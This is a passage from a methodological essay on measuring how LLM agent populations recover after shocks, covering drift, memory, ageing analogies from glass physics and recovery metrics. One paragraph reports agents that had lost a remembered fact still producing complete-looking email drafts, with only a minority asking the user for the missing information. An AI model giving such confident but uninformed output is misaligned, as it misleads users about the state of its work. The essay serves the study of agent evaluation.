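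One of the thirteen tests resembles a shock. In three 200-round runs with GPT-4-mini, Kong and colleagues added unrelated passages to the agents' prompts every 30 rounds but did not write them to memory. The passages displaced the conversations only briefly. The average distance was 0.203 ± 0.041 from the first ten rounds and 0.302 ± 0.120 between runs. They conclude that the passages did not redirect the conversations towards lasting diversity.

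The result is consistent with the idea that a shock fades quickly when it leaves little in the record. It does not test that idea, because no comparison runs wrote the passages into memory, and the agents' replies to the passages presumably did enter memory. The result also gives no return time. The researchers scored text in blocks of ten rounds, so they could not time a recovery shorter than ten rounds, and they could not follow one for more than 30 because the next passage always arrived by then.

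Three runs is also a small number. Kong and colleagues ran five models six times each to check how much this matters. Averaged over the models, the standard error of the distance between runs was 0.066 with three runs and 0.033 with six. For GPT-4-mini it fell from 0.046 to 0.028. *Which Memory Operation Drives Recovery?* used ten runs for each of six conditions to study how agents with different memory settings cope when their tasks change from coding to mathematics.

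Predicting the drift would take less work than running the controls, but the predictions may be too inaccurate to replace them. Kong and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the first 50 rounds of their long runs and used it to predict the level at which each model would settle. The predictions missed by 0.060 on average, which is large relative to a typical late distance of about 0.19. If most of the change after a shock is drift, an error of that size could easily hide the shock's effect.

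These groups only talked, and a population with payoffs might drift differently. But drift also occurs outside the laboratory. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that people configure and steer. Across 30,076 agents, each agent's posts became less varied over several weeks, and the agents became slightly more similar to one another. A minority stayed highly varied, so the average drift is a poor guide to what a particular agent would have done. Geng and colleagues found that accumulating context can also shift agents' stated beliefs.

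A live network can't be rerun without the shock, but an experimenter can compare the shocked agents with others active at the same time. Lai and colleagues similarly ranked each agent against all agents active in the same week to allow for changes in the platform. Ranks cannot show a change that affects everyone equally. Agents in a shared network also influence one another, so unshocked neighbours may be partly shocked themselves. On Moltbook, communities with more novel agents also had more varied posts from their other members, although this correlation doesn't establish influence. Separate copies of a population avoid this problem because agents in one copy can't influence those in another.

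### The age of the population at the time of the shock

The same shock may affect a population that has just started differently from one with hundreds of rounds on record. Physicists have this problem with glass, which looks solid below a certain temperature, though its properties keep changing very slowly as it relaxes towards equilibrium, a process called ageing. *Relaxation and physical aging in network glasses* (2016), a review, describes the standard experiment, in which the experimenter cools a liquid abruptly, waits for a chosen time and then measures. The result depends on both the waiting time and the temperature.

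According to *Aging in glassy systems*, the longer an experimenter waits before applying a force to a glassy material, the less the material responds, and the response takes about as long to develop as the waiting time.

In the append-only record described earlier, a longer record makes the population both harder to displace and slower to recover. The table extends that example to more ages. The agents react at half strength to what they read, and they had always cooperated before the five rounds of forced defection. In the control runs, they never defect.

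| Rounds before the burst | Defection when the burst ends | Rounds to halve it | Rounds until it falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 75 | 2,475 |
| 50 | 4.5% | 165 | 1,081 |
| 100 | 2.4% | 315 | 490 |
| 200 | 1.2% | 615 | 100 |

Whether age makes a population more resilient depends on the definition of return time. The oldest population takes about eight times as long as the youngest to halve its displacement, but about 1/25 as long to reduce it to 1% of its initial size.

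If agents see only the last ten rounds, their age stops mattering in this model after round ten, because the amount of text in their prompts stops growing. Similarly, the time glass takes to relax above its transition temperature does not depend on how long the experimenter has waited.

The analogy may not hold for real agents, because a population with a long record might become easier to disturb, whereas a glass stiffens because it settles. Liu and colleagues found that pairs with long memory windows often cooperated less. Zhu and colleagues found that agents with a store of past conversations recalled facts less accurately as similar material accumulated, even though the facts were still stored unchanged. Their benchmark replaced the model only at session 30, so it does not show whether the timing mattered. No known study has shocked agent populations at several ages.

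An experimenter could give the same shock after, for example, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 rounds, and report return time as a function of age. Evenly spaced ages would waste runs if the effect of age grows in proportion to age, as it does in the model. *Theoretical perspective on the glass transition and amorphous materials* (2010) shows a simulated glass measured at 20 logarithmically spaced waiting times, up to 100,000 steps. The same review notes that simple quantities such as density change very slowly with age, even though other properties depend on age. Steady cooperation in the control run is therefore not enough to show that age no longer matters.

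The same control runs can serve as the reference for every age if the experimenter saves their files at each age, shocks copies, and lets the originals continue. With 20 runs at each of five ages, this takes 100 shocked runs and 20 control runs, rather than 100 of each.

### What to report in place of one return time

The most informative result is the distance to the control run at every round. A single number is easier to compare, but each candidate leaves something out. Even the average distance can hide whether all runs are recovering slowly or some are not recovering at all. In an invented example without chance variation, two groups of 20 shocked runs start 30 points below the control run. In group A, all the runs recover slowly, at 0.05 per round. In group B, 14 runs recover quickly, at 0.3 per round, and 6 stay 30 points below.

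| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap after 10 rounds | 18 points | 10 points |
| Average gap after 50 rounds | 2.5 points | 9 points |
| Runs within 4 points after 10 rounds | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Runs within 4 points after 50 rounds | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Time until the average gap is below 4 points | 40 rounds | never |

At round 50, group B's average gap is 9 points, but none of its runs is 9 points down. The share of runs that return shows the split between runs that have recovered and runs that have not, but it depends on the deadline and does not show how far the other runs are from recovery. It also needs a control group of unshocked runs. If chance makes individual runs vary around their average with a standard deviation of 6 points, only about half of the unshocked runs will be within 4 points of that average at any moment. If 50% of shocked runs have "returned"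 by that measure, the group may have fully recovered. With three runs, the share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

Performance after a fixed delay is easy to compare across systems, but the choice of delay can change which system comes out ahead. Group B is ahead after 10 rounds and group A after 50. *ShiftBench* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a measure of this kind, Recovery@T, for agents whose memory has to cope with a change in the material. Zhang ranked memory policies, the rules for what an agent stores and retrieves, by accuracy over a long run and by recovery after the change. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.30 on a test set called LoCoMo and 0.02 on another, HaluMem-Long, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

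Zhang describes both results as reversals, although 0.02 is what unrelated rankings would give. Either way, long-run accuracy would have been a poor guide to which policy recovered best. Recovery from a lasting change also differs from return after a shock, because the old conditions do not come back. The same applies to *AgentChangeBench*, which reports a recovery time after a user changes goals mid-conversation. Both measure how quickly an agent adapts to new conditions.

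Another option is to measure the time until the shocked and control runs are statistically indistinguishable. This makes recovery look faster in small experiments, because they can't detect small gaps. Suppose the true gap starts at 30 points and shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per round, so that it falls below 4 points at round 20. Individual runs vary by 6 points, and the experimenter counts a gap as detectable if it exceeds two standard errors.

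| Runs in each group | Gap no longer detectable | Gap shown to be under 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | round 11 | not possible |
| 20 | round 21 | round 50 |
| 100 | round 29 | round 26 |

With three runs, the population seems to recover in 11 rounds, although it is still about 10 points down at that point. The last column uses a stricter rule that requires the gap plus two standard errors to be less than 4 points. Under this rule, a small experiment detects recovery late or not at all, and a larger one gets closer to the true 20 rounds. The experimenter still has to choose the 4-point limit, and should do so before seeing the data.

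Users often care about whether task performance recovers, but agents with similar success rates can need very different amounts of work to recover. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tested ten methods for controlling a simulated household robot on 400 tasks. Two of them, Reflexion and CoPAL, succeeded in 56.3% and 55.8% of tasks, but the extra work they needed to recover from disruptions differed by a factor of 4.8. The paper calculates this extra work relative to undisturbed runs at the same stage of the task, which serve as controls. Among successful attempts, physical disturbances raised the extra work from 11.6 to 36.3, a difference that the success rate does not show.

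Agents can also lose information and still score well. Zhu and colleagues asked agents to do tasks that depended on a remembered fact, such as drafting an email to the user's gym. Agents that had lost the fact usually still wrote a draft that looked complete, and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing information. A population could likewise have a normal task score even though its records had been altered.

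Ordinary performance doesn't reliably predict recovery either. *Recovery-Bench* starts agents from the histories of failed attempts, so they have to work with a record of earlier mistakes. GPT-5 did worse than other models when it started afresh but improved significantly in these tests. To learn how a population performs after a shock, an experimenter has to test it with the record the shock left.
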